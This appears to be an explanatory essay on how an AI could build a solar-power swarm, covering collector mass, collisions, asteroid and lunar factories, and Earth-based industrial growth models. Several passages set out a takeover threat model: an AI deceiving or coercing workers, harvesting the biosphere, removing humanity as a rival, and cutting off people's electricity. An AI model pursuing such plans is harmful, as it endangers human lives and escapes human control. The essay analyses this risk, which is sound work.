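Films thin enough for a belt-built swarm already exist. IKAROS, a solar sail that JAXA launched in 2010, had a plastic sail 7.5 micrometres thick, or about 11 grams per square metre. But the whole spacecraft had a mass of about 310 kilograms for about 196 square metres of sail, or 1.6 kilograms per square metre. LightSail 2, which the Planetary Society launched in 2019, had a mass of about five kilograms for 32 square metres of sail, or around 150 grams per square metre. At that density, a complete sphere at Mercury's distance would take 2.6 times the mass of the asteroid belt. Larger sails would have less mass per square metre, because one computer and one radio can serve a bigger area.

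The lightest solar cells are also close to the necessary weight. In 2024, researchers at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, reported flexible cells made from perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals. The cells were less than 2.5 micrometres thick and produced up to 44 watts per gram. At 20% efficiency in full sunlight, they would weigh about 4.6 grams per square metre, six times the statite limit. A sphere of such cells at Earth's distance would weigh a little over half as much as the asteroid belt. These figures exclude the frames, cables and steering that a working collector would need.

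Solar cells are difficult to use close to the Sun because they get too hot. Collectors in a complete sphere can lose heat only outwards, since their inner sides face other hot collectors. Black collectors would reach about 630 kelvin at Mercury's distance and 394 kelvin at Earth's. Ordinary solar cells produce almost nothing at 630 kelvin, so the cells would have to be farther out, where a sphere needs more material.

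Mirrors and heat engines can work closer to the Sun, but the engines need radiators. At Mercury's distance, a square metre of mirror collects nine kilowatts. An engine that turns a third of this into power has to shed about six kilowatts, which takes around 0.4 square metres of radiator at 600 kelvin, radiating from both sides. Spacecraft radiators weigh several kilograms per square metre, so they would add at least a kilogram for each square metre of mirror. This is at least 17 times the mass the whole asteroid belt could provide per square metre, so the radiators would have to be thin films too.

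Equipment for sending the power elsewhere adds still more mass. In 2018 engineers at the California Institute of Technology described a prototype tile with solar cells, electronics and antennas for beaming power as radio waves. It weighed 1.5 kilograms per square metre, about 2,000 times the statite limit. An AI could avoid some of this mass by putting its computers on the collectors and using the power there.

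The asteroid belt has far too little material for thicker cells. Peters (2025) estimates in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that a partial sphere of silicon cells at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon to generate 4% of the Sun's output. He placed it beyond Earth's orbit to protect conditions on Earth. At 20% efficiency, the cells would cover a fifth of the sphere, and the silicon would be about 0.2 millimetres thick, roughly the same as the wafers in today's rooftop panels.

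This much silicon has the mass of 54 asteroid belts, or about 500 times the silicon in the belt if all of it resembled the Ryugu and Bennu samples. Mercury could not supply it either, because even if its rock were pure silica, it would hold only about a third of the silicon Peters's swarm needs. Peters assumes present-day wafers, and cells two micrometres thick would need a hundredth as much silicon.

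Placing the collectors closer to the Sun would also reduce the material needed. Wright concludes that the best use of limited mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. A sphere at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun has a hundredth of the area of one at Earth's distance, so the belt could provide 850 grams for each square metre. The collectors would be at about 1,250 kelvin, and an ideal engine working between the Sun's surface temperature and theirs could still convert 78% of the energy, against 93% at Earth's distance. Approaching 78% would require machinery that runs reliably at that temperature, which no present-day electronics can do.

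A partial swarm would also be useful. The belt has enough mass for about 1.4% of Armstrong and Sandberg's sphere, even with their heavy collectors. If a third of the light became usable power, this would produce 1.8 × 10²⁴ watts, around 90 billion times what humanity uses now. An AI could begin with asteroids and fairly crude collectors, then use this power to build lighter ones or move on to a planet. Wright puts the area of solar panels that people have placed in Earth orbit at very roughly 0.1 square kilometres, a tenth of what the Mercury plan assumes at the start.

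### Collisions

A swarm of thin collectors contains a vast number of objects, and fragments from a collision at orbital speed can destroy more of them. In *Ground to Dust* (2025), Brian Lacki calculated how long such a swarm would last if its builders disappeared. Lacki is an astronomer with Breakthrough Listen, which looks for signs of alien technology, and he wanted to know whether abandoned swarms would survive long enough to be found.

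Lacki found that collectors on randomly arranged orbits would soon collide if nobody looked after them. In a thick shell of such orbits, the average time before a collector is hit is about the orbital period divided by the product of 2π and the fraction of the star's light that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at Earth's distance, this is about two months. Each collision would release hundreds of fragments, each fast enough to shatter something much larger. Lacki's simulations suggest that this cascade, once started, would grind the swarm to small pieces in a little over two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) repeats the conclusion that a full swarm of this kind would self-destruct immediately if left untended.

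Lacki's preferred layout nests circular belts, each tilted slightly more than the one inside it, so that no two orbits cross and neighbouring collectors move in almost the same direction. But the gravity of other planets gradually disturbs the belts. Jupiter's pull would turn circular orbits tilted more than 39 degrees from its own into long ovals that cut across the rest of the swarm. Lacki expects this to wreck an unattended swarm at Earth's distance within a few hundred thousand years. A narrower range of tilts would last longer but would miss the light leaving the Sun's poles.

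Statites do not orbit, so they would collide at much lower speeds, but nothing pushes them back into place after a nudge. Sunlight and gravity weaken with distance at the same rate, so a statite that balances at one distance from the Sun balances at any other. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) shows that a simple bubble of hovering reflectors is unstable and looks for ways to stabilise it without active control. Tilted sails, meteor damage and sunspots would all upset the balance. Lacki adds that the Sun is slowly brightening, which would push unadjusted statites out of the solar system within about 100,000 years.

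An AI still running its swarm could correct all of this. Lacki calculates that, at Earth's distance from the Sun, a collector with an areal density of a tonne per square metre could gain about 0.14 kilometres a second of delta-v every thousand years by reflecting starlight, which is probably enough to cancel the disturbances from planets. A collector of 57 grams per square metre would gain about 2.5 kilometres a second every year, so light collectors are much easier to steer than heavy ones. Collisions would become dangerous if steering failed across much of the swarm at once, because repairs would have to begin within weeks.

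Upkeep would also use material. Lacki describes self-replicating robots that would collect debris and turn it into new collectors, but sunlight would blow away the smallest grains, so the swarm would occasionally need fresh material. He also says the builders might remove planets that disturb the swarm. Taking a rocky planet apart requires less energy than throwing it out of the solar system.

### Weak sunlight, long journeys and loose rubble

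The belt's weak sunlight, about 180 watts per square metre at Ceres, would slow an industry's early growth, but thin collectors can more than make up for it. If a collector weighs 10 grams per square metre, takes 180 megajoules per kilogram to make (the Mercury plan's allowance) and converts a third of the sunlight at Ceres's distance, it would generate the energy used to make it in about eight and a half hours. Armstrong and Sandberg's heavier collector at Mercury takes 2.7 days. Thin cells might take ten times as much energy per kilogram as mirrors and frames, which would raise the time at Ceres to three and a half days. The same thin collector would still recover its energy about 50 times faster at Mercury.

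Distance is harder to compensate for. Hayabusa2 took six years to fetch its sample and OSIRIS-REx took seven, even though both went to asteroids near Earth. Sites in the belt would be scattered around the Sun, so any site that couldn't make everything it needed would wait years for a missing part from another asteroid.

Collectors built in the belt would then have to travel inwards, and thequantummilkman suggests using solar sails. A mirror with an areal density of 57 grams per square metre could spiral from Ceres's orbit to Mercury's in about 22 years by steering with sunlight. At the statite limit, the trip would take a year or two. Heavy collectors would spend years in weak light on the way, so it might be faster to keep them in the belt at first and use their power to make more.

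Small asteroids are also awkward to dig. Ryugu and Bennu each have an average density of about 1.2 grams per cubic centimetre, so roughly half of their volume is empty space between loose rocks. In 2019 Hayabusa2 fired a two-kilogram copper projectile into Ryugu at two kilometres a second. It left a crater more than 14 metres wide, far larger than the same shot would make on Earth, because little besides Ryugu's weak gravity held the ground together. When OSIRIS-REx touched Bennu in 2020, its sampling arm sank about half a metre into the surface. NASA said the spacecraft would have kept sinking if it had not fired its thrusters to back away. Stones then jammed the sampler's lid open, and some of the material drifted off.

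Scooping up such ground takes little force, but a machine has nothing firm to grip, and a drill that pushes down also pushes its machine up. Debris knocked loose can take hours to settle or may escape, so engineers have proposed wrapping a small asteroid in a bag before breaking it up. Machines can stand more easily on larger asteroids such as Ceres, where gravity is about 3% of Earth's. A few large bodies hold most of the belt's mass, so most of the mining for a swarm would take place on them, and they are still easy to leave.

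No company has yet mined an asteroid. Two American firms, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, were founded in the early 2010s to do so but had trouble raising money. Other companies bought them in 2018 and 2019, before either had reached an asteroid. In February 2025 the Californian company AstroForge launched a small probe, Odin, to photograph an asteroid that it hoped was metallic, but lost contact soon after launch. It then planned a second craft, Vestri, to land on a metal-rich asteroid. Spacecraft have so far brought about 127 grams of asteroid material to Earth. China's Tianwen-2, launched in May 2025, is due to bring back more from the near-Earth asteroid Kamoʻoalewa in late 2027.

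## The case for the Moon, and a plan based on Mars

Most detailed plans for an industry in space begin on the Moon, mainly because it is close. A ship can reach it in three days and leave on almost any date, whereas replacing a broken part on Mercury or Ceres could take months or years. Lifting material off the Moon takes less than a twentieth of the energy it takes on Earth, and, as on Mercury, there is no air to interfere with a mass driver.

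The Moon is also near enough to control from Earth. A radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to go there and back, compared with roughly 10 to 23 minutes for Mercury and half an hour to an hour for Ceres. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, therefore expects that people could run a lunar factory from computers on Earth, while a factory on Mercury, on Mars or in the asteroid belt would need astronauts. An AI could send computers running a copy of itself instead, so distance would matter less to it. But those computers would make the seed heavier, and on the Moon the AI could leave most of them out and run the machines from its existing data centres.

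The Moon has enough rock for a complete swarm only if the collectors are thin. A sphere of absorbing statites at Earth's distance from the Sun would use 0.3% of the Moon's mass, equal to a surface layer about 1.9 kilometres deep. At that distance, collectors as heavy as Armstrong and Sandberg's would need the mass of 15 Moons. Planners therefore often treat the Moon as a first base. Shubov would use it to make propellant for ships going to Mercury.

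### How a mass driver works

A mass driver is an electric motor stretched into a line. Coils surround a long track, and the load rides in a carrier with its own magnets. As the carrier moves, electronics switch on the coils in sequence, so those ahead pull it and those behind push it. At the end of the track, the carrier releases its load, brakes and goes back for another. Braking can recover some of the energy.

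The energy needed to launch each kilogram is half the square of its launch speed. For the Moon's escape speed of 2.38 kilometres a second, this is 2.8 megajoules, or 0.8 kilowatt-hours, before losses. Dividing this energy by the acceleration gives the track length. At 100 times Earth's gravity, the track would be 2.9 kilometres long on the Moon, nine on Mercury, 13 on Mars and 64 on Earth. A shorter track needs a higher acceleration and more power during each launch.

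Henry Kolm, one of the engineers who developed the idea, sketched a version for Earth, where the job is much harder. According to Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, Kolm imagined firing a one-tonne projectile the shape of a telephone pole up a shaft 7.8 kilometres deep. It would accelerate at 1,000 times Earth's gravity for 1.26 seconds and leave at 12.3 kilometres a second. The machine would draw an average of 60 gigawatts during the launch, about as much as 60 large nuclear reactors produce. The same projectile would need about a twenty-seventh of the energy to escape from the Moon.

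### NASA's self-copying factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought engineers and academics together for ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara in California to study automation in space. One team designed a lunar factory that could make copies of itself. The design grew out of Robert Freitas's earlier work on a self-copying space probe. The study's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), is still the starting point for most later work.

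The lunar seed would weigh about 100 tonnes and use 1.7 megawatts. It would spend its first year unpacking and laying itself out as a disc 120 metres across. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the components. Five paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory, bring the soil in and put the waste back in the pit. Chemical plants would separate the soil into elements, and workshops would cast and cut these into parts for robots to assemble. A roof of solar cells three to four metres above the floor would provide the power and would extend as the factory grew outwards.

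The team aimed for complete *closure*, meaning the factory would make all of its own parts, including computer chips, from local materials. The soil of the Moon's dark plains suits this fairly well. It is about 41% oxygen, 20% silicon, 13% iron, 7% aluminium and 6% magnesium, with far more iron than Mercury's surface. But it has very little carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen, about 100 parts per million or less of each.

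After setting itself up, the seed would produce 100 tonnes of its own kind of machinery in each working year. How fast the industry then grows depends on how the machines divide the work. If every seed builds a copy on its own, the number doubles each working year. If all of them work on one copy at a time, two seeds finish the next copy in half a year and three finish the one after in a third of a year. Each new machine starts helping sooner, and the number grows about 2.7 times a year. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated both cases:

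| Working years | Calendar years | Output if each seed works alone (tonnes a year) | Output if all seeds cooperate (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1.2 million |
| 15 | 30 | 1.6 million | 184 million |
| 19 | 38 | 26 million | 10 billion |

They allow two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the Moon's two-week nights would stop a solar-powered factory half the time. They say output could reach a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years", but those are working years, and the estimate holds only if all the machines work as planned.

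The growth rate was an assumption. Freitas and Merkle explain that the team chose a 100-tonne seed partly because NASA could expect to land that much and partly because many of the machines would be hard to make any smaller. The team chose the one-year copying time on similar grounds, not from a detailed production schedule. Its estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes for the seed's total mass and from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts for its power use. Another group, in the Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980), proposed a 37-tonne lunar installation that would make a second mass driver, chemical plant and machine shop in 90 days. Its chemical plant would produce only about 23 tonnes of metal and silicon in that time, so the installation probably could not copy itself completely.

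About three billion seeds would cover the entire Moon. Reaching that number would take about 65 calendar years at the slower of the two growth rates and about 45 at the faster one. The factories would then generate around 5 × 10¹⁵ watts, 250 times as much as humanity uses. Even if they used all of it to lift rock, launching the material for a sphere of statites at Earth's distance from the Sun would take nearly 4,000 years. A lunar industry therefore could not build a swarm quickly using only the sunlight that falls on the Moon. As in the Mercury plan, it would have to put collectors in space early and use their power to launch more.

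### Starting with less than a full factory

NASA never built the factory. Researchers at its Kennedy Space Center later worked out a plan, which first appeared in 2013, to begin with much less hardware. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose landing a set of machines that cannot copy itself and letting the industry improve with each generation.

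The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. It turns 20 kilograms of soil an hour into four kilograms of parts.

The second generation would be worse than the first because the first machines would have to make it from poor alloys. Metzger and colleagues assume that it would need 2.5 times the mass to do the same work, and compare it with the machinery of the 1700s. Later generations, built to designs sent from Earth, would be comparable to the machinery of the 1800s and then the 1900s, until the sixth could make everything it needed. Earth would supply the hardest parts, such as chips, until the Moon could make its own.

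They modelled this in a spreadsheet, with a new generation every two years. If the machines ran as fast as possible, the plan would need 41 tonnes landed from Earth, and the sixth generation would have about 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. At half that speed, it would need 12 tonnes from Earth, and the Moon would end up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. They estimated that self-sufficiency would take about 20 years.

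The results depend heavily on two inputs, printing speed and how much of the time the machines have power. Commercial 3D printers of the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that speed each generation of machines could take up to ten years to make the next. Metzger and colleagues assumed about 0.5 kilograms an hour and suggested casting parts in printed moulds to go faster still. They also assumed that the machines had power 70% of the time, which is possible only on a few high peaks near the poles. At 40%, which is more typical of the rest of the Moon, the industry would end up less than a tenth as large.

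People on Earth would control the robots at first. To cope with the 2.5-second delay, an operator would work in a virtual copy of the site, and the robot would imitate what the operator did there. The robots would take over as they improved. By the end they would need to learn from success and failure. Metzger and colleagues compared this ability to the intelligence of a mouse and expected robots to have it by about 2030. An AI that could already run factories without people would meet this requirement from the start, but it would still have to deal with slow printers and long nights.

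Metzger and colleagues thought polar ice was essential for making plastics, rubber and propellant, but too scarce to support an industry for long. The fifth generation would therefore set aside material for six spacecraft that would carry 72 tonnes of machines and robots to the asteroid belt. The trip to Ceres would require a delta-v of 9.5 kilometres a second and about 1,400 tonnes of hydrogen and oxygen, less than 3% of the fluids that the lunar plants would have made by then.

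They expect energy use to triple every year from the fifth generation on, doubling about every seven and a half months. This is close to the eight and a half months implied by the Mercury plan. If energy use tripled every year, it would pass that of the United States after 11 years and, if nothing slowed it, reach the Sun's total output after about 40.

The paper calls its assessment very rough and leaves out the cost of developing the machines and paying the operators. A follow-up, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), describes a human outpost beside the machines as highly desirable and puts the cost, with the outpost included, at under 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station. An AI would save money by doing without the outpost, but it would then have no people there to improvise repairs.

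### SpaceX's plans and existing hardware

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX says it intends to build factories on the Moon. Musk raised the idea in February 2026, in a post announcing that SpaceX was buying his AI company xAI, and returned to it on 4 August in SpaceX's first quarterly earnings call. According to *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (Wall, 2026), robots in the factories would build Starmind satellites, which carry AI computers, and a mass driver would launch them. SpaceX wants to operate a million of these satellites in Earth orbit first.

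Musk told investors that this could scale to 1,000 times Earth's economy "in terms of intelligence launched to space", and perhaps to a million times. In October he wrote on X that a lunar mass driver could launch AI satellites with a petawatt of capacity every year, as reported in The News International's *Elon Musk proposes Moon mass driver for Petawatt-scale AI compute*. A petawatt is 10¹⁵ watts, or about 50 times humanity's current power use.

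If each kilogram of satellite supplied 100 watts, including the mass of its computers and radiators, the claimed petawatt a year would require launching ten billion tonnes a year, about five times the world's annual steel production. Launching it would take a continuous 0.9 terawatts even with a perfectly efficient mass driver. NASA's lunar factory would reach that output after 38 calendar years, and only on the faster of its two schedules.

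Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that making things on the Moon is not a ludicrous idea, because satellites would take less fuel to launch from there and fuel is the most expensive part of a launch. Propellant is in fact only a small part of the price of launching today's rockets. The Moon's low gravity would still help, because it allows a much smaller rocket, or none if there is a mass driver. But Suermann's comparison assumes that factories already exist on both the Moon and Earth, and Kovac notes that starting a lunar factory would be extremely expensive.

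SpaceX has no factory on the Moon, and nobody has yet refined metal there. In August 2026 the company's giant rocket, Starship, was preparing for its fourteenth test flight, after a flight in which it released 20 satellites and briefly caught fire after splashdown. The company's space division lost $542 million in the quarter. NASA plans to complete a permanent lunar base with a nuclear reactor by 2032, which would provide some of the power and experience that a factory needs.

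Mass drivers are a little further along. Kolm and the physicist Gerard O'Neill built small laboratory models in the 1970s, and the US Navy's newest type of aircraft carrier launches planes with an electromagnetic catapult. The catapult accelerates planes to a few hundred km/h, but a load leaving the Moon would need to reach about 8,600 km/h.

### A swarm around Mars

Jack Smith, then an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, chose Mars for a swarm meant to supply Earth with power, in a plan he posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022. He rejects Mercury because its surface is too hot and a spacecraft must change speed by 12.6 kilometres a second to enter orbit there, compared with 2.8 at Mars. Ships can also use Mars's thin air to slow down before landing. Mars's crust is about 14% iron, while Mercury's is about 1%. He accepts that sunlight is much weaker at Mars.

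Smith's satellites would be mirrors 20 metres wide, each folded into a cylinder and weighing about 290 kilograms. They would circle Mars at a height of 55 kilometres and reflect sunlight to power stations on the ground, which would beam the energy to Earth. At best, 2.77% of the sunlight that reached the mirrors would arrive as useful power. The swarm would catch only about two trillionths of the Sun's output, although Smith's abstract describes the 2.77% as a share of that output. Supplying the 18.5 terawatts that humanity used in 2019 would take 5.51 billion satellites. An AI that used the energy on Mars would have about five times as much, because none would be lost in beaming it to Earth.

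Several of Smith's figures are wrong. He places Mars at 1.88 times Earth's distance from the Sun, but that is the length of its year in Earth years. The distance is 1.52, so its sunlight is about 1.5 times as strong as he assumes. But his satellite count also ignores the half of each orbit that the mirrors would spend in Mars's shadow. Correcting both errors would raise the count to about 7.3 billion. He gives the mirrors a thickness of five centimetres and a mass of 89 kilograms, but metal that thick would weigh 89 tonnes. A sheet weighing 89 kilograms would be 0.05 millimetres thick. Mars's atmosphere begins to slow arriving spacecraft at a height of about 125 kilometres, so his mirrors, at 55 kilometres, would soon fall out of orbit.

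Smith's calculation of how fast the swarm could grow is useful despite these errors, because he includes a limit that Armstrong and Sandberg leave out, the rate at which satellites can be launched. His first simulation has one mass driver, which launches a satellite every five seconds, or 6.3 million a year. At that rate, launching the whole swarm would take 873 years, however much power the mirrors collected. The simulated swarm is still far short of its target after 125 years, even if 90% of its power goes into building more of it.

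Growth in this case is exponential only at first, while power is scarce. Based on Smith's figures, the launcher would become the bottleneck after roughly three decades, when the swarm had about 12 million satellites. Extra power would then not speed up growth, and the swarm would add the same number of satellites each year.

Smith then adds one mass driver a year. The swarm reaches its target after 47 years if 90% of the power stays on Mars for construction, 60 years if 70% does and 83 years if half does. If 99% stays, it takes about 45 years, and Smith allows four more for setting up, which gives his total of about fifty.

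He calls this growth exponential and expects the swarm to reach between 10 and 100 terawatts after about 45 years. But adding one launcher a year increases the launch rate only linearly. Launchers running nonstop from the first day would take about 41 years to launch the satellites for 18.5 terawatts and 97 years for 100 terawatts. Exponential growth would require the factories to multiply the launchers as fast as they multiply the mirrors. A lunar industry has the same problem if its output levels off. If it added a steady petawatt of capacity a year, it would take 380 billion years to match the Sun's power output.

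Smith's mirrors also have a much longer energy payback time, about 1.8 years compared with 2.7 days in the Mercury plan. He allows 10¹² joules for each satellite, which delivers about 18 kilowatts on Mars. Most of the difference comes from Mercury's stronger sunlight, and the rest from Smith's higher energy allowance per square metre and lower efficiency.

Armstrong and Sandberg's feedback loop runs faster partly because they assume that launching capacity always keeps up with the power supply. This is easy at first, because the first square kilometre of panels could power the launch of 34 kilograms a second, and one of Smith's mass drivers can handle 58 kilograms a second. But if nearly all of Mercury leaves in the last four years, the launch rate would have to be about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ kilograms a second. This would take about 44 trillion of Smith's mass drivers, each ten kilometres long, or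 more than one for every two square metres of Mercury's surface. Much larger loads or faster firing would reduce the number. An industry that needed only a thin layer of collectors would have far less to launch and could spread the work over a longer time.

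## The case for starting with Earth

Any plan for the Moon, Mars, Mercury or the asteroids starts with a small seed that has to grow before it can do much. On Earth, the mines, refineries, chip plants and power stations already exist, along with the people and suppliers who keep them running and the data centres that would house the AI. Earth's power stations generate about 3.5 terawatts on average, more than a thousand times what the first square kilometre of solar panels in the Mercury plan would deliver. To catch up, the Mercury industry would have to double ten times, which would take about seven years at the pace the plan implies. NASA's lunar seed would have to double 21 times.

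Earth's economy also already makes everything it uses, so a factory that needs a rare bearing or a new pump can usually get one within days or weeks.

Present-day industry needs people, which weakens this head start. An AI without robots could not drive the trucks or repair the furnaces, so it would have to hire, deceive or coerce human workers until it had built replacements for them.

### Using what is closest

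Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of AI, argues that an AI indifferent to people would use whatever matter and energy was at hand, including living things. Some people suggest that it would mine asteroids and leave the biosphere alone, because the biosphere holds so little energy. Soares replies that the AI could harvest both, and that living things would be worth using if they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. Extra energy at the start would let the AI think, design or build sooner. Soares adds that an earlier start would let it reach more distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach.

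Besides energy, Soares gives the risk of competition as a reason for an AI to act on Earth early. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival. He thinks taking humanity apart would probably be easier than protecting a whole industry against whatever people built next.

Wood easily passes his energy test, because foresters use only a few per cent of its energy to fell, chip and haul it. But an AI with few machines would also have to consider their other uses, such as digging coal or laying solar panels. It would burn living things first only if that was the best use of its machines at the time.

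### From human hands to robots

How long machines would stay scarce depends on how fast industry could grow. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more robot factories, and divide it into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone's camera and giving instructions. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could multiply physical output by about ten. By their estimate, bringing ordinary workers closer to the best would double output, running every firm as well as the best ones would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Together these factors multiply to twelve, which they round down.

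A tenfold gain is worth more than three doublings, and it is available only on Earth, because the workers are there. But the estimate for better-run firms looks high. Damon Binder, whose work on automated economies is discussed below, attributes only about a third of the gap between average and top factories to factors such as management and training, which an AI could improve. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error.

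In the second stage, robots replace the workers and can collectively build more of themselves. Forethought estimates in two ways how long the first doubling of the robot population would take:

- US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note prints billions by mistake). If they made only factories and machines, they could replace everything they own in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less.
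- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker would do about $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. New factories cost more than rented ones, and rushing construction costs more still, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour then brings it back to about one.

For comparison, the world's most recent doubling of its robots took six years.

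Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Evidence from other industries suggests that costs halve with every one to five doublings of production, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving the cost would double the growth rate. Taken literally, this implies infinite growth in a finite time. If the first three doublings took a year each, and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the next three would take a year and a half in total, and all the doublings together would never take more than six years.

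Growth could not keep speeding up forever. To estimate the upper limit, Davidson and Hadshar look to animals with brains, since bacteria might not be able to build anything complicated. Their fast example is the fruit fly, and their cautious one is the rat, whose population can double in about six weeks in good conditions. The third stage, nanotechnology, might approach these speeds because small machines can take in material faster relative to their weight. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week.

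Davidson and Hadshar also think that the number of robots could be doubling in less than a day before Earth ran out of room. This would require costs to fall quickly. If costs halved only once every three doublings, reaching that speed would take 27 doublings. If we start from today's roughly five million industrial robots and assume each uses a kilowatt, the robots would by then need nearly four times all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

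### What an economy needs to copy itself

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder uses official statistics to reach a similar figure for the first doublings. Binder trained as a physicist and works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

His method uses *input-output tables*, in which a government records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity and ore. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns. Together, the tables show what the whole economy needs to make its products, including more factories.

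An imaginary economy that makes only steel illustrates the calculation. Suppose producing a tonne a year takes a plant containing 0.8 tonnes of steel, running the plant uses up 0.4 tonnes a year, and repairs take another 0.1. That leaves half a tonne a year for new plant, so the economy can grow by 0.5/0.8, or about 62% a year, and double in 13 months.

With hundreds of industries the numbers become tables:

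x = Ax + Dx + λKx

Here x lists each industry's output, A gives the materials each industry uses per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment itself. The growth rate is λ, so the doubling time is 0.69/λ. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible growth rate and the mix of industries that sustains it. That mix contains far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy.

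Binder used the American tables for 2017, the latest available at full detail. He assumed that robots and computers could do every job in production and that methods would otherwise stay the same. A robot would cost $30,000 and work around the clock in place of labor paid $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. He based the computing needs of AI that does the thinking on rough estimates for the human brain, which are uncertain by a factor of about 10,000.

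On these assumptions, the economy could double about once a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment.

The table gives doubling times from Binder's work under different conditions. Most are calculated from his growth rates.

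| Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2017 methods and normal working hours | 15 months |
| 2017 methods, factories running as hard as in a national emergency | 10.5 months |
| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining | 14 months |
| Half of all output reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar panels and four-hour batteries in place of fossil fuels | 22 months |
| Existing or past methods, chosen again for cheap labour | 4 to 8 months |

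Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate significantly. His detailed figures show a larger effect than this suggests, with a doubling time of just over two years at normal working hours, though growth would still be very fast by present standards.

Minerals would slow growth only a little. According to the appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts containing Binder's full calculations, an economy ten times as large would need about 3.3 times as much equipment to mine each tonne of copper, but only 1.4 times as much for iron. Oil is the exception, because about 1,500 billion barrels remain and building an economy five times the present size would take at least 2,500 billion. Coal could last for many doublings, and an AI that did not care about the climate could keep burning it, although burning that much would be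 disastrous for the climate.

### The first four years

Today's economy does not have the mix of industries that would grow fastest, and shifting to it takes time. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) models this shift across 71 industries, with an imaginary planner choosing which to expand while people keep consuming as much as they do now. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because today's economy makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires.

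Electricity is the slowest essential industry to expand because it is already large and power stations need so much equipment. If everything ran around the clock and new plants worked the moment their materials arrived, the planner could double the output of power and other utilities in 2.4 years. With realistic construction delays, this takes about four years. If half of all output goes into investment and new plants take six months to start working, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second only 2.3 more. The number of robots grows from nearly zero to tens of millions in the first few years.

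Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most. America has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but much of that is housing, shops and hospitals, which are of little use for making machine tools. The planner also cannot take anything that people still need.

An AI that was indifferent to people would not have to leave them their share of electricity. Homes, shops and offices use roughly two thirds of American electricity, so cutting them off could give industry about three times as much power without any new power stations. The AI would still need lines to carry the power and machines to use it. Even so, the slowest part of the model's first four years depends on people keeping their share, and an AI that started on Earth might get through it much faster by taking that share.

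### Better recipes and thinner panels

Present-day factories are designed to save expensive human labour and to last for decades. Neither matters much to an economy of cheap robots that doubles every year. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder therefore lets production methods change. He removes offices, driver's cabs and other things needed only by human workers. He also brings average factories closer to the best ones, makes equipment cheaper and less durable, and allows production methods from 1947 onwards wherever old and new products are comparable. The growth rate of the American economy, calculated in this way, has more than halved since 1947, because factories have replaced workers with machines that take longer to reproduce themselves. With all these changes, the economy doubles every four to eight months.

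Construction delays become more important at this speed, for the same reason that the five-year delay dominates the Mercury plan. If an industry makes κ times its own value in new equipment each year, and the equipment takes τ years to start working, its growth rate λ satisfies:

λ = κe^(−λτ)

An industry that makes twice its own value each year doubles every 4.2 months with no delay and every 7.3 months with a half-year delay. Making its machines twice as productive would cut the doubling time to 2.1 months without the delay, but only to 4.9 months with it.

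An engineer who commented on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought the biggest gain would come from making everything smaller. Most industrial processes run about five times as fast at a fifth of the size, the engineer argued, so a miniature economy could double in around five weeks and later build a full-sized one. Furnaces and electric motors do not benefit this way, and nobody has built such an economy.

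Binder's minimal solar power system, which Epoch AI mentioned, goes further by not requiring technology that is already in use. An economy that runs on solar power can grow only as fast as the energy payback time of its panels allows. For solar power today, that time is about a year and a half, including everything that supports the panels. Most of a panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors, which is pointless in an economy that doubles every few months, so Binder designed his system to last one year.

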